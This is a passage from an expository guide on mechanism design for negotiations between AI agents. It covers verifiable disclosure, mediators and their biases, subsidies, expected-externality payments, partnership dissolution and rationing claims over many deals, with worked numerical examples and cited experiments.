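This also helps explain why knowledge did not help in the experiment with rice and bread. An agent that makes the only offer can simply name the other side's limit. With all ten models, sellers earned more than under coarse disclosure when they made the only offer and only they knew both limits. When buyers started, the same knowledge left sellers no better off with nine of the ten models. An agent that bargains over several rounds must also hold firm, and the informed agents of Miceli-Barone and colleagues conceded too readily.

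### Claims that the other side can check

So far, agents could claim anything about their limits without proof. When agents can prove a fact, they tend to reveal it, because silence looks suspicious. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose both sides know that the block of computing time is worth 100 dollars to the buyer, and they set the price halfway between that value and what the buyer believes the seller's cost to be. The seller can prove its cost with audited accounts.

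1. If no seller proved anything, the buyer would assume the average cost of 50 and pay 75 dollars. A seller with a cost of 60 could then show its accounts and get 80. So every seller with a cost above 50 does so.
2. Silence now means a cost between 0 and 50. The buyer assumes 25 and pays only 62.50, and every seller with a cost above 25 prefers to show its accounts.
3. The same reasoning applies to the sellers who remain, until only a seller with a cost of 0 has no reason to speak.

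The argument depends on three conditions. First, proof must be cheap. If an audit costs 5 dollars, sellers with costs below 20 dollars stay silent. Second, the buyer must know that the seller has proof to show. If half of all sellers have no usable accounts, a silent seller may simply have nothing to show, and sellers who do have accounts stay silent when their cost is below about 41 dollars. Third, the buyer must infer from silence that the seller's cost is low. If it keeps assuming a cost of 50 dollars when it hears nothing, every seller with a lower cost profits from silence. The credulity scores above suggest that language models may need an explicit instruction to make this inference.

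Disclosure also fails if the other side can use the proof to take the whole gain. In the earlier example, a seller with a known cost of 0 makes a single offer of 50 dollars. A buyer with a value of 40 dollars could prove it, but the seller would then ask for 40, leaving the buyer no gain.

Less precise evidence works better here. Suppose a buyer who values the block at less than 50 dollars can prove that, but not its exact value. The seller asks such a buyer for 25 dollars and still asks everyone else for 50. The seller's expected profit rises from 25 to 31.25 dollars, the buyer's from 12.50 to 15.63, and the total from 37.50 to 46.88. Erdogan and colleagues cite a similar 2018 result by Glode, Opp and Zhang, who found that partial, verifiable disclosure can reduce the losses from a seller's high price. The evidence has to concern something the principal can't arrange just for the negotiation.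 An account balance of 45 dollars wouldn't prove a low value, because a buyer who values the block at 80 could easily put only that much in its agent's account.

Another solution is to reveal a figure only to an agent that has already bound itself not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton analysed such arrangements in 2023 for programs that can read each other's commitments. For example, a seller's agent could disclose its cost only if the buyer's agent also discloses its value and its code commits it to an equal split. If either condition fails, the two agents bargain as usual. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that agents can misreport their figures freely.

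Some agents would still decline to share verified figures. With verified figures and an equal split, each side of the computing-time example expects 8.33 dollars, compared with 7.03 from the best sealed bids. But a buyer that already knows its value is 100 expects only 25 dollars from the equal split and 28.13 from sealed bids, where it can hide how much it wants the block. Every buyer with a value above about 85 also does better with sealed bids, as long as refusing to share figures does not reveal that its value is high. Principals are more likely to agree to share before they know the figures for a particular deal, for instance in a year-long contract.

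Sopher and Sopher tested a similar arrangement with people. Participants could agree to split the true gain equally, and the experimenters revealed both figures after the trade. If either side declined, the pair used sealed bids. Participants captured 87 percent of the gains when they chose before learning their own figures and 82 percent when they chose afterwards, compared with 73 percent without the option. On average, only 55 percent of pairs agreed to the equal split.

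### None, coarse or full disclosure

If the agents only need to agree on a price, the operator should not tell them each other's exact limits. A posted price works without this information, and in a sealed-bid procedure, knowing the limits can lead both sides to claim the same money. An operator that wants as many deals as possible over a single good might still disclose everything, but it should then fix how the price divides the gain. Otherwise, the agent that makes the decisive offer may take nearly all of it.

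It is usually safe to tell both agents whether a profitable price exists. A seller with a cost of 30 dollars that makes a single offer asks for 65 dollars with or without this information, because the information rules out only buyers that would have refused that price anyway. It also saves the agents from negotiating in the half of encounters where no deal makes sense. Somebody trustworthy must know both the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay to provide it.

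For a contract with a few terms, the operator can disclose which terms each side cares about most, but not how much it cares about them. More detail is worth trying when there are many terms, or when the agents often fail to find the narrow range of prices that suits both. Erdogan and colleagues paired different models and found that all six pairings scored better under full disclosure when the available gain was $15 or less. When the gain was more than $35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored worse under full disclosure. In the trading game, exact values helped most when a mediator received them instead of the agents.

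Telling only one side both limits is risky. If that side also makes the only offer, every worthwhile deal can go through, but the other principal earns next to nothing and may leave.

Whatever the operator discloses, an agent should not change its estimate of the other side's limit based only on an unchecked claim. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 said that an offer of $25 was below its cost. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent with a value of $26.60, wrote in its private reasoning that the cost was probably above $25. It then raised its offer to a final $26, which the seller also refused, giving up a profit of $3.60. A simple rule in the seller's software to accept any profitable final offer would have saved the deal.

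The same disclosure can help one model and hurt another, so the operator should run the same cases at each level of disclosure with the models that will take part. It should record the total gain and each side's share separately, and repeat the trial when a principal changes its model.

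## Decide whether a mediator would help

Agents that won't reveal their limits to each other may still reveal them to a mediator. A mediator hears each side privately and recommends an outcome, but cannot impose it. It can be a person, a simple program or a language model. A good mediator can help agents leave a bad equilibrium or find terms they overlooked, but it can't remove the loss that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem describes.

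### The limit still applies

The theorem covers agents that report to a perfect third party. For the block of computing time, a mediator with no money, no power to compel the agents and no information of its own therefore can't raise the expected gain above 14.06 dollars. Sealed bids can reach that figure without a mediator.

A well-meaning mediator may do worse, because the second-best rule requires it to refuse every deal with a gain below 25 dollars. If the seller reports a cost of 40 dollars and the buyer a value of 60, the mediator believes a trade would create 20 dollars, so it will recommend one if it wants to help. Agents who expect this exaggerate more, because exaggerating is less likely to lose them a deal.

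Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, study a third party that never blocks a trade it believes is worthwhile. Even with the power to make a final decision, it always falls short of the second best. Its best approach is to ask vague questions, so that it doesn't learn too much. When costs and values are evenly spread, it should ask each side one yes-or-no question. It asks the seller whether its cost is below 50 dollars and the buyer whether its value is above 50, and orders a trade at 50 if both say yes. If only the buyer says yes, the cost and the value both average 75, so the third party expects no gain from ordering a trade. This is equivalent to a posted price of 50 dollars and yields the same 12.50 dollars. Eilat and Pauzner let each agent send only one message, and they acknowledge that more rounds might achieve more.

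To get the full 14.06 dollars, a designer needs a mediator that will refuse good deals. A fixed program suits this task better than a language model instructed to be helpful. The agents must also be unable to resume bargaining on their own after a refusal.

The theorem assumes that each agent knows its own figure from the start. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, drop this assumption. Their mediator goes back and forth between the parties, proposing terms and helping each one gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. In their model this always leads to an efficient settlement, which a one-step procedure can't guarantee. A mediator may therefore help a principal more if it has not yet worked out what it needs.

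### Choosing a plan and breaking a deadlock

Many negotiations fall well short of the second best, so a mediator could help. Sealed bids, for example, have a bad equilibrium in which both agents fix on a price of 90 dollars and gain only 4.50 dollars per encounter. A mediator who knew neither agent's figure could still send both agents the straight-line formulas before they bid. Neither agent would gain by departing from the formulas if the other followed them, and the expected gain would rise by 9.56 dollars.

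*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two principals must each choose how their agents will communicate. One prefers free text and the other prefers a structured format. If they choose the same format, the principal who prefers it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, both choose at random and their choices clash slightly more than half of the time, so each expects a payoff of only 0.92. A mediator can instead pick the format by tossing a coin and tell both principals the result. Neither has a reason to disobey if the other obeys, and each expects 4.

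A mediator can also spare both sides from making the first concession. Suppose the seller's agent keeps asking for 60 dollars and the buyer's agent keeps offering 40. Both would accept 50, but whichever proposes it may get a counteroffer that treats 50 as the new starting point. The mediator can ask each agent privately whether it would accept 50 and announce the answers only if both say yes, so an agent that refuses never learns whether the other was willing. This works best if the mediator makes only one proposal, because an agent that expects a better proposal later has a reason to refuse the first.

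### Does confidential talk achieve more than direct talk?

Theorists disagree about whether a mediator can also help by controlling what each side learns. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) find that a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing in a large class of disputes.

The original example concerns two countries, but it also works for two firms that dispute 100 dollars. The first firm would win a trial 40 percent of the time, and a trial would cost it 10 dollars. The second firm's legal costs are either 10 or 50 dollars, with equal probability, and only the second firm knows which. The first firm makes a single demand. If it demands 50 dollars, the second firm always accepts. If it demands 90, the second firm accepts only if its legal costs are high. The larger demand brings in 60 dollars on average, so the first firm demands 90, and half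 of these disputes go to trial.

A mediator that passes on what the second firm says doesn't help. If the second firm had high costs, it would claim they were low, because it would lose 40 dollars by telling the truth. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, the second firm can safely be honest, but the first firm learns nothing and still demands 90.

Fey and Ramsay prove that direct talk can achieve whatever such a mediator can, provided that each side's private information concerns only its own costs, either side may still refuse the final settlement, and the mediator can't change the rules of the bargaining. The proof shows how the two sides can do the mediator's work themselves.

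1. By the revelation principle, the mediator's whole procedure amounts to a rule that turns two honest reports into a recommendation, perhaps with the help of a lottery.
2. The two sides announce their figures to each other simultaneously, each with a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the result for the lottery. Neither can rig it, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is.
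3. Both sides do what the rule recommends. If either does anything else, both reject the settlement and go to trial. Neither gains by this, because the recommended outcome is at least as good for each side as a trial.

The last step works because learning the rival's costs doesn't change what a firm can expect from a trial. Fey and Ramsay mention a similar result that Matthews and Postlewaite proved in 1989 for sealed bids between two traders. These results show only that suitable talk exists, and agents may not find it. The threat in the last step is also harsh, since both sides go to trial over any departure from the plan. So a mediator may still be the easier way to get the same outcome.

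Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach the opposite conclusion for disputes in which each side's strength is private. Suppose a trial uses up 20 of the 100 dollars, and each firm has a strong case with a probability of 40 percent and a weak one otherwise. Two equally strong firms can each expect 40 dollars from a trial. A strong firm can expect 60 against a weak one, which gets 20. A fixed equal split fails, because a strong firm that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52 dollars from a trial. With these figures, their model gives the following plan for the mediator:

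| What the firms report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in favour of the strong firm 75% of the time, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 37.5% of the time, otherwise quits, and the firms go to trial |

A strong firm that receives a proposal of 50–50 can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The percentages make both equally likely, so the firm would get 50 dollars on average at trial and has no reason to refuse. If it knew the rival was weak, it would insist on 60. A weak firm that claimed to be strong would get more from weak rivals, but would sometimes face a strong one in court. These effects cancel out, so the weak firm expects 47 dollars whether it lies or not.

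Under this plan, 10 percent of disputes go to trial, and even an arbitrator with the power to impose settlements can't lower that rate. The arbitrator would always give a strong firm facing a weak one $57.50, which is the average of the mediator's two proposals.

If the firms instead announce their strength to each other, a strong firm always knows when its rival is weak and never accepts less than 60 dollars. Claiming strength becomes more tempting, so more pairs of strong firms must go to trial to deter false claims. The share of disputes that end in court rises to 13.3 percent. Hörner and colleagues compare the mediator only with simple direct talk lasting one or two rounds.

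The two theories are consistent because Fey and Ramsay assume private costs, while Hörner and colleagues assume private strength. A designer can ask whether an agent would value its own fallback differently if it knew the other side's secret. In a sale of computing time, the answer is usually no, since the buyer's value doesn't change what the seller gives up. The answer is yes if the two sides may end up in court and each has evidence that the other hasn't seen.

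The mediator must also be able to quit. When both firms report that they are strong, they would be better off with an equal split than a trial, but under the plan the mediator must walk away in most of these cases. If the mediator always kept looking for a settlement, a weak firm would risk nothing by claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk.

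### Mediators that know something themselves

A mediator with its own source of information can help even when only costs are private. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and war game results with both governments to show that neither would benefit from war. Similarly, a marketplace that hosts the seller's machines might know how many are idle tonight.

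Burcu Savun's study of international mediation, which Fey and Ramsay cite, predicts that mediators with a lot of independent information succeed 39.7 percent of the time and those with none succeed 1.4 percent of the time. The comparison probably overstates the value of information, because Savun measured it by embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator influence. Fey and Ramsay analyzed 688 disputes and found no significant effect from mediators who only carried information between the sides.

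In a laboratory experiment, 212 students negotiated a border dispute in pairs. Pairs reached agreement more often with a mediator that could only relay messages and offer advice than with no mediator, but their average payoff did not improve. It improved when the mediator could offer rewards and threaten punishments.

### Letting the mediator act for the agents

Agents can also authorise a mediator to choose for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a reliable third party that acts for any agent that permits it to, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Agents can still act for themselves, but in a mediated equilibrium no agent gains by doing so. The rule makes this possible by specifying how the mediator will act for the agents who joined if another stays out.

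An example from Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrates this, although they use it for other kinds of mediation. Two principals, A and B, choose the models that will bargain for them. B can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens B's bargaining position. The payoffs are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | A: strong model | A: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| B: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
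| B: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| B: strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| B: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

A always does better with the cheap model, and B always does better with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore end up with 3.90 each, although both would earn more with strong models and no tool.

Suppose A and B can let a mediator choose for them. If both do, it picks strong models and no tool. If only one does, it picks the cheap model for that principal, and adds the tool if that principal is B. When both join, A gets 3.91 and B gets 4.23. Either would get at most 3.90 by staying out alone, so both join voluntarily. A lottery improves the result further. If the mediator picks cheap models without the tool 90 percent of the time, and otherwise gives only A a strong model, the expected payoff is 4.50 for A and 3.95 for B.

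Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that platforms mediate when principals design their agents. A platform could ban certain tools, attach payments to choices, coordinate choices through joint recommendations, or decide what information principals receive. In the example, banning the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47, slightly more than the lottery's 8.45. However, B would get 3.85, less than before the ban. They acknowledge that interventions can discourage innovation and leave some participants worse off.

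Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that in many settings, a mediator can keep good behaviour stable even if groups of agents could agree to deviate together. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Routing Mediators*, extend this to fair and efficient outcomes. These results don't remove the limit on bilateral trade, because an agent with a private reservation value still has to tell the mediator what it is, and can lie.

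### Improving a deal after the agents have made it

People often sign deals that leave out terms both sides would have liked. In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a remedy called a post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach a deal on their own. A third party then speaks to each privately and proposes a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept it.

Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this idea in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, with GPT-4.1 as the third party. 344 people negotiated in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. The first deal was final for some pairs, while for the others the model interviewed each side about its interests and then drafted a new agreement.

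Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. In nine of the other ten, only one side accepted. The mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, 0.74 points higher than the other group, and also considered their agreements fairer.

The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added other terms, such as a closing date, a method of payment or help with the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any term besides the price.

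Yang and Nyarko argue that disclosure becomes safer once the parties have set a price. Suppose two agents have agreed on 50 dollars for a block of computing time tomorrow. Before the deal, the buyer's agent hid that its job was urgent because the seller could have asked for more. Now it can tell the mediator. If the seller's machines are idle tonight, both sides may gain by starting the job then. If the seller refuses, the original deal still stands.

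They also cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang on procurement auctions, in which suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best. Suppliers recommended that location 42 percent of the time when asked before the auction and 94 percent of the time when asked after winning it. Advice given before the auction could help competitors drive the price down.

One objection, which Yang and Nyarko discuss, is that the second stage is just another negotiation with a better fallback. If the seller learns that an early start is worth 15 dollars to the buyer, it can refuse to move the date unless it gets a share of that money. The mediator can limit this by keeping the buyer's reasons secret and making a single proposal that leaves the price unchanged.

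Agents that foresee the second stage may also behave differently in the first. A seller's agent might withhold an easy concession, such as the early start, to trade it for something later. A buyer's agent might agree to a poor first deal because it expects the mediator to improve it. But agents that expect a valuable second stage lose more if they fail to reach a first deal, so they might reach one more often. Firms whose agents use the procedure thousands of times will have much more opportunity to learn such tactics than people who go through it once.

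The experiment also doesn't show how much value the mediator created. Yang and Nyarko measured acceptance and satisfaction, not money, and a person may accept a harmless clause about paperwork without gaining much from it. The other group wasn't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. Yang and Nyarko offered each participant a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement and told them they weren't competing with their partner for it. People with more at stake might reveal less, and AI agents might behave differently from people.

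Earlier software for the same purpose had less success. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which only 52 of the 163 pairs with inefficient deals entered the second stage, and 21 improved their deal. That system relied on preferences users had stated before the negotiation, and users had to reopen the talks themselves. A language model can ask about current preferences and write the new proposal, so the parties only have to accept or reject it.

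A second stage of this kind can't recover the value that agents lose when they bargain only over a price. Once they have made a deal, any change in the price hurts one of them, and if they have missed a worthwhile deal, the second stage has no agreement to improve.

### A mediator that knows both sides' values

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator in their game where two AI agents trade units of two resources. They used four models and 30 markets in which one agent had more room to take a larger share at the other's expense. In the mediated version, a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade, and the two agents privately accepted or rejected it.

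When the mediator knew both agents' exact values, the total gain came close to the maximum. When it knew only the order of each agent's preferences, or nothing about them, the agents did better by exchanging up to eight messages with each other. They could learn from the conversation, while the mediator had to make its proposal from what it already knew. The experiment changed the objective, the prompt and the procedure at once, so it can't show which of these mattered most.

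The experimenters gave the mediator the true values, so the agents had no chance to lie. In a real negotiation, agents that refuse to be open with each other could lie to the mediator instead. In the earlier example, agents A and B together gain most by swapping two X for two Y. If A claims that X is worth 75 dollars a unit to it, rather than the true 30, the mediator calculates that one X for two Y is the best trade both will accept. A then gains 30 dollars more than it would from the even swap, and B gains 70 dollars less.

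### Signs that a mediator is worth its cost

A trial should compare the mediator with both unrestricted haggling and the cheapest alternative. If the agents only have to settle the price of computing time, even a perfect mediator adds at most 1.56 dollars per encounter to what a posted price of 50 dollars achieves. If the mediator costs more than that per encounter, the posted price is better.

A mediator can help more when the contract has many terms and the agents' own deals mention few of them. The tester can check whether it does by scoring its proposals on both principals' true values instead of counting acceptances. A mediator may also help if pairs of agents with the same figures get very different results, since they may be settling on different equilibria, or if many talks deadlock at prices that both sides would have accepted. The case for a mediator is strongest when it has reliable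 information that neither side could get from the other.

### Signs of bias and gaming

The first thing to check is how the mediator is paid. Suppose it earns a percentage of the price and proposes a single price for the block of computing time without knowing the buyer's or the seller's figure. A price of 50 dollars would produce the most deals, but a price of 66.67 dollars earns the mediator the most. At the higher price, the total gain before commission falls from 12.50 to 11.11 dollars. The seller's profit rises from 6.25 to 7.41 dollars, while the buyer's falls from 6.25 to 3.70 dollars.

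*Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) analyses mediators who gain from a higher price, such as estate agents on commission. If the commission is small enough, such a mediator can achieve more in total than a seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but an unbiased mediator always does better. A flat fee for each case removes the incentive to raise the price.

Several patterns in the records suggest that something is wrong:

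- The same principal gets worse terms when it switches roles, even though the tester has mirrored the costs and values.
- Sellers report higher costs to the mediator from month to month, or buyers report lower values, while their real figures stay the same. The tester can measure this directly by giving the agents known figures and comparing them with the reports.
- A false report improves an agent's terms without making a refusal more likely. To check, the tester can rerun the mediator on the same case with one report changed.
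- The mediator never quits, or it makes a better proposal whenever an agent rejects the first one. Agents will soon learn to reject first proposals.
- One side's offers change right after the other confides in the mediator, which suggests a leak. Whether the agents can trust the mediator with their secrets is a separate problem that its good intentions don't solve.

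## Change the rules so that more value can be reached

In the running example, even a perfect mediator cannot capture $2.60 of the available value per encounter. Capturing it requires dropping one of the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which places a burden on somebody.

### Outside money

A sponsor can pay the part of the information rents that the gains from trade don't cover, which is 16.67 dollars per encounter in the running example. With a smaller subsidy of 1.67 dollars per encounter, the smallest gain at which the rules can let the agents trade falls from 25 dollars to about 21, and the expected gain rises from 14.06 to 14.77 dollars.

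Bei and colleagues calculate how much each subsidy guarantees when cost and value are independent, whatever their distributions. The last column gives the best possible result for the block of computing time.

| Subsidy, as a share of the first best | Guaranteed share of the first best | Share in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
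| 10% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| 25% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small subsidy helps most in the worst markets, where the budget is so tight that each outside dollar allows several dollars' worth of trades. When the subsidy equals 1 percent of the first best, another dollar raises the guarantee by $3.92. At 10 percent, another dollar adds $1.15, and at 25 percent it adds $0.57.

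In the running example, even the first dollar of subsidy adds only about 50 cents of new value. The subsidy goes to the agents' principals, so it isn't lost. With the full 16.67 dollars, their joint profit rises from 14.06 to 33.33 dollars, but only 2.60 of the increase comes from better trades. A sponsor should therefore have another reason to want the trades, or at least not mind enriching the principals.

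The sponsor also needs to know the most it could pay in a single encounter. If the buyer pays the reported cost and the seller receives the reported value, the sponsor pays 100 dollars when the cost is 0 and the value is 100, six times the average. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) reduces this maximum to 25 dollars without changing the average. Its rule charges each agent whatever the other side would have gained by trading at 50 dollars, and refunds 12.50 dollars, the average of that charge. Whenever the cost is below 50 dollars and the value is above it, the buyer then pays 37.50 dollars, the seller receives 62.50 dollars, and the sponsor pays the 25-dollar difference.

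Each agent still does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports, because the added charge depends only on the other side's figure. But the agents carry more risk. A buyer with a value of 20 dollars that meets a seller with a cost of 30 dollars pays 7.50 dollars and gets nothing, although no buyer loses money on average.

The cap also limits what agents can gain by colluding. Suppose the cost is 70 dollars and the value is 30, so no trade should happen. Under the uncapped rules, the agents could report a cost of 0 and a value of 100 and collect 100 dollars. They would lose 40 dollars on the trade and have 60 left to share. Under the rules of Le and colleagues, they already receive 25 dollars between them for honest reports, and no false reports would bring in more.

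Bei and colleagues show that a designer can also keep the subsidy the same whatever the agents report, but an agent then does best by reporting honestly only if the other agent does too. Someone could still collect a fixed subsidy by registering two agents that have no machines and no job to run. The operator has to check that the traders are real, and should limit how often the same pair can collect.

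### Compulsory participation

An organisation that can order its members to take part doesn't need a sponsor. Kenneth Arrow, and independently Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published a suitable mechanism in 1979. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism, because each agent pays for the average effect its report has on the other side.

In the running example, the block changes hands whenever the value exceeds the cost. Whether or not it does, the buyer pays the seller

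25 + (v² − c²)/200 dollars,

where v and c are the reported value and cost. A negative result means that the seller pays the buyer.

1. A buyer that reports 70 instead of 69 gets the block in one more encounter out of a hundred, from a seller with a cost of about 69.50 dollars. The average cost to sellers rises by 69.5 cents, and so does the buyer's payment.
2. If the block is worth 70 dollars to this buyer, the extra encounter brings it an average of 70 cents, so it is right to report 70 instead of 69. Reporting 71 would cost another 70.5 cents, which is more than the buyer would gain.
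3. A seller that reports 30 instead of 31 sells to one more buyer in a hundred, to whom the block is worth about 30.50 dollars. It receives 30.5 cents more.
4. Each agent therefore gains from a change in its report only if the two sides together gain. All the money passes between them, so the budget balances in every encounter.

Every worthwhile trade happens, and each side earns 8.33 dollars on average, compared with 7.03 under the best sealed bidding. But a buyer with value v expects a profit of v²/200 − 8.33 dollars, so buyers with values below about 40.8 dollars expect to lose money by joining, as do sellers with costs above about 59.2 dollars. A buyer with a value of 20 dollars loses 6.33 dollars on average. If it meets a seller with a cost of 30 dollars, it pays 22.50 dollars without getting the block.

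Compensating only the losers would not reduce the operator's bill, even though their losses average only 4.54 dollars per encounter. The operator can recognise a loser only by its report, and other agents would copy that report to collect the compensation. To keep reports honest, the operator would have to pay every buyer and every seller 8.33 dollars, which again totals 16.67 dollars.

Forcing participation is most practical inside one organisation. If two departments of a company trade computing time, the company can order both to use the mechanism and needn't care much which of them profits. Independent firms would leave, starting with those that expect to lose most. The payments also depend on how likely each value is assumed to be. If buyers' values actually lie between 50 and 100 dollars, a seller will no longer do best by reporting honestly, because its payment is based on the wrong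 average.

### Agreements signed before the figures are known

Two independent firms may accept the same rules voluntarily if they sign before either learns its own figure. At that point neither knows whether it will lose under the rules, and each expects 8.33 dollars per encounter. The participation constraint still holds, but it applies at signing instead of after the firms learn their figures. Whichever firm later draws a bad figure bears the cost, and the contract must stop that firm from withdrawing.

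The two firms can sign a contract for a year and have their agents report fresh figures every evening. This works well when the figures change from day to day. The seller's cost may depend on how many machines other customers are using that night, and the buyer's value on which jobs have come in. It works less well when the differences are permanent. A seller whose old machines always cost more than 60 dollars to run knows in January that it would lose money all year, so it won't sign. Separate contracts for old and new machines would help, as long as the buyer can tell the machines apart.

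If agents sign early, a designer can even make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the other side does, without ever needing outside money. Le and colleagues show that this is possible if the average buyer's value is at least the average seller's cost, and in some other cases. In the running example, the operator would add $16.67 to each agent's charge under the capped rules described above. It would then take in at least $8.33 in every encounter, and $16.67 on average.

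That average equals the entire gain from trade, so the firms need some of the money back. If the operator returns a fixed 8.33 dollars in every encounter, it never runs a deficit, but the firms share only 8.33 dollars, less than they would earn with sealed bids. If it returns 16.67 dollars, the firms get the full gain, and the operator breaks even on average but may lose up to 8.33 dollars in an encounter. The expected-externality payments avoid this problem, but they rely on each agent expecting the other to be honest.

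Sometimes only one side needs to commit early. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, consider a buyer that already knows its value and a seller that doesn't yet know its cost. If the values are private in the theorem's sense, fully efficient trade is possible without outside money. In the running example, however, the buyer's rent uses up the whole 16.67 dollars, so the seller only breaks even on average and has no positive reason to sign.

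### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one side owns the whole good at the start. Suppose instead that two firms each own half of a block of computing time. Each firm's value for the whole block is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and a half share is worth half as much. The firm with the higher value should buy the other out. The average gain is 16.67 dollars, the same as the first best in the running example.

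The rents are much smaller because a part-owner doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell. An owner that overstates its value gets a better price if it sells, but risks paying too much if it buys. With equal shares, the incentives to overstate and understate cancel out for a firm with a value of 50 dollars, so it needs no rent. A firm with a value of v needs (v − 50)²/200 dollars. This averages 4.17 dollars per firm, or 8.33 dollars in total, which the gain easily covers.

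If one firm owns a share r of the block, the total is

rents = 8.33 + (100r − 50)²/100 dollars.

The rents are 12.33 dollars for a 70 to 30 split, 24.33 for 90 to 10, and 33.33 for 100 to 0. The last figure is twice the gain, as it was for a separate buyer and seller. Rents equal the gain when the larger share is 78.9 percent, so fully efficient division is possible if each firm owns between about 21 and 79 percent. More generally, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that when the partners' values come from the same distribution, efficient division is always possible with equal shares and never possible with sole ownership.

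A simple auction is enough when the shares are close to equal. Both firms submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the block and pays the other firm half of the average bid. In equilibrium, each firm bids two thirds of its value plus 16.67 dollars. Firms with values of 70 and 30 bid 63.33 and 36.67, so the first firm pays 25 dollars for the other's half. The bids differ from the firms' true values, but both firms use the same formula, so the one with the higher value always wins. In the ordinary sale, the buyer and seller use different formulas, which blocks some trades.

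The auction does not account for ownership shares, and a firm that owns more than 57.7 percent may refuse to join. Cramton and colleagues handle larger shares by compensating the larger owner before the bidding starts. In their more general game, losing bidders may also have to pay, which gives partners a reason to form a cartel and submit only one serious bid.

Many partnership contracts use a different rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This isn't fully efficient, because the first partner does best by naming a price between its own value and 50 dollars. For example, a firm that values the block at 70 dollars prices it at 60, so a partner that values it at 65 buys it. Still, the rule loses only 1.04 of the 16.67 dollars in this example.

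Ownership has to be shared before the negotiation starts. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to allocate mobile telephone licences by lottery, Cramton and colleagues recommended that the applicants pool their chances and bid among themselves for the licence. After a lottery, the winner would be the sole owner, facing buyers whose valuations are private, and resale could no longer be fully efficient. Similarly, a company that buys a cluster for two departments can give each of them half from the start. A seller that already owns the whole block would have to give up a share first, and if it already knows its cost, selling that share raises the original problem.

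For agents trading two different assets, Figueroa and Skreta find that efficiency is possible precisely when ownership is misaligned with the way the assets complement each other. For example, two machines may work best as a pair but belong to different firms. The firms can then gain more from trade, which leaves more money to pay the rents.

### Ration the claims over many deals

An agent that trades only once can always claim to gain little from the trade. If the same two agents trade many blocks, the rules can limit how often each of them makes that claim. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) show in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that such limits remove nearly all of the loss when there are enough independent decisions.

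One of their examples, stated in units of ten dollars, is the earlier case in which the expected gains from trade were 5 dollars too small to make full efficiency possible. The seller's cost for each block is 0 or 80 dollars and the buyer's value is 20 or 100, all equally likely. Full efficiency would yield an average gain of 35 dollars per block, and the best procedure for a single block yields 33.33. The rule change is to let the agents trade many blocks at once.

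1. The seller must claim a cost of 0 on exactly half of the blocks and a cost of 80 on the rest. The buyer must claim a value of 100 on half and 20 on the rest.
2. The agents trade each block at the price halfway between the two claims, unless the claims are 80 and 20.
3. Suppose the seller's real costs are 0 on half of the blocks and 80 on the other half. If it is honest, it sells all the cheap blocks at an average price of 30 dollars and half of the expensive ones at 90. Its profit averages 17.50 dollars per block.
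4. If it swaps its claims, it sells half of the cheap blocks at 90 dollars, but it must also sell all of the expensive ones at an average price of 30. It then loses an average of 2.50 dollars per block.

The seller can no longer exaggerate everywhere, so it uses its claims where they are true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that an agent can secure nearly its full target profit by being as honest as the quota allows, whatever the other agent does.

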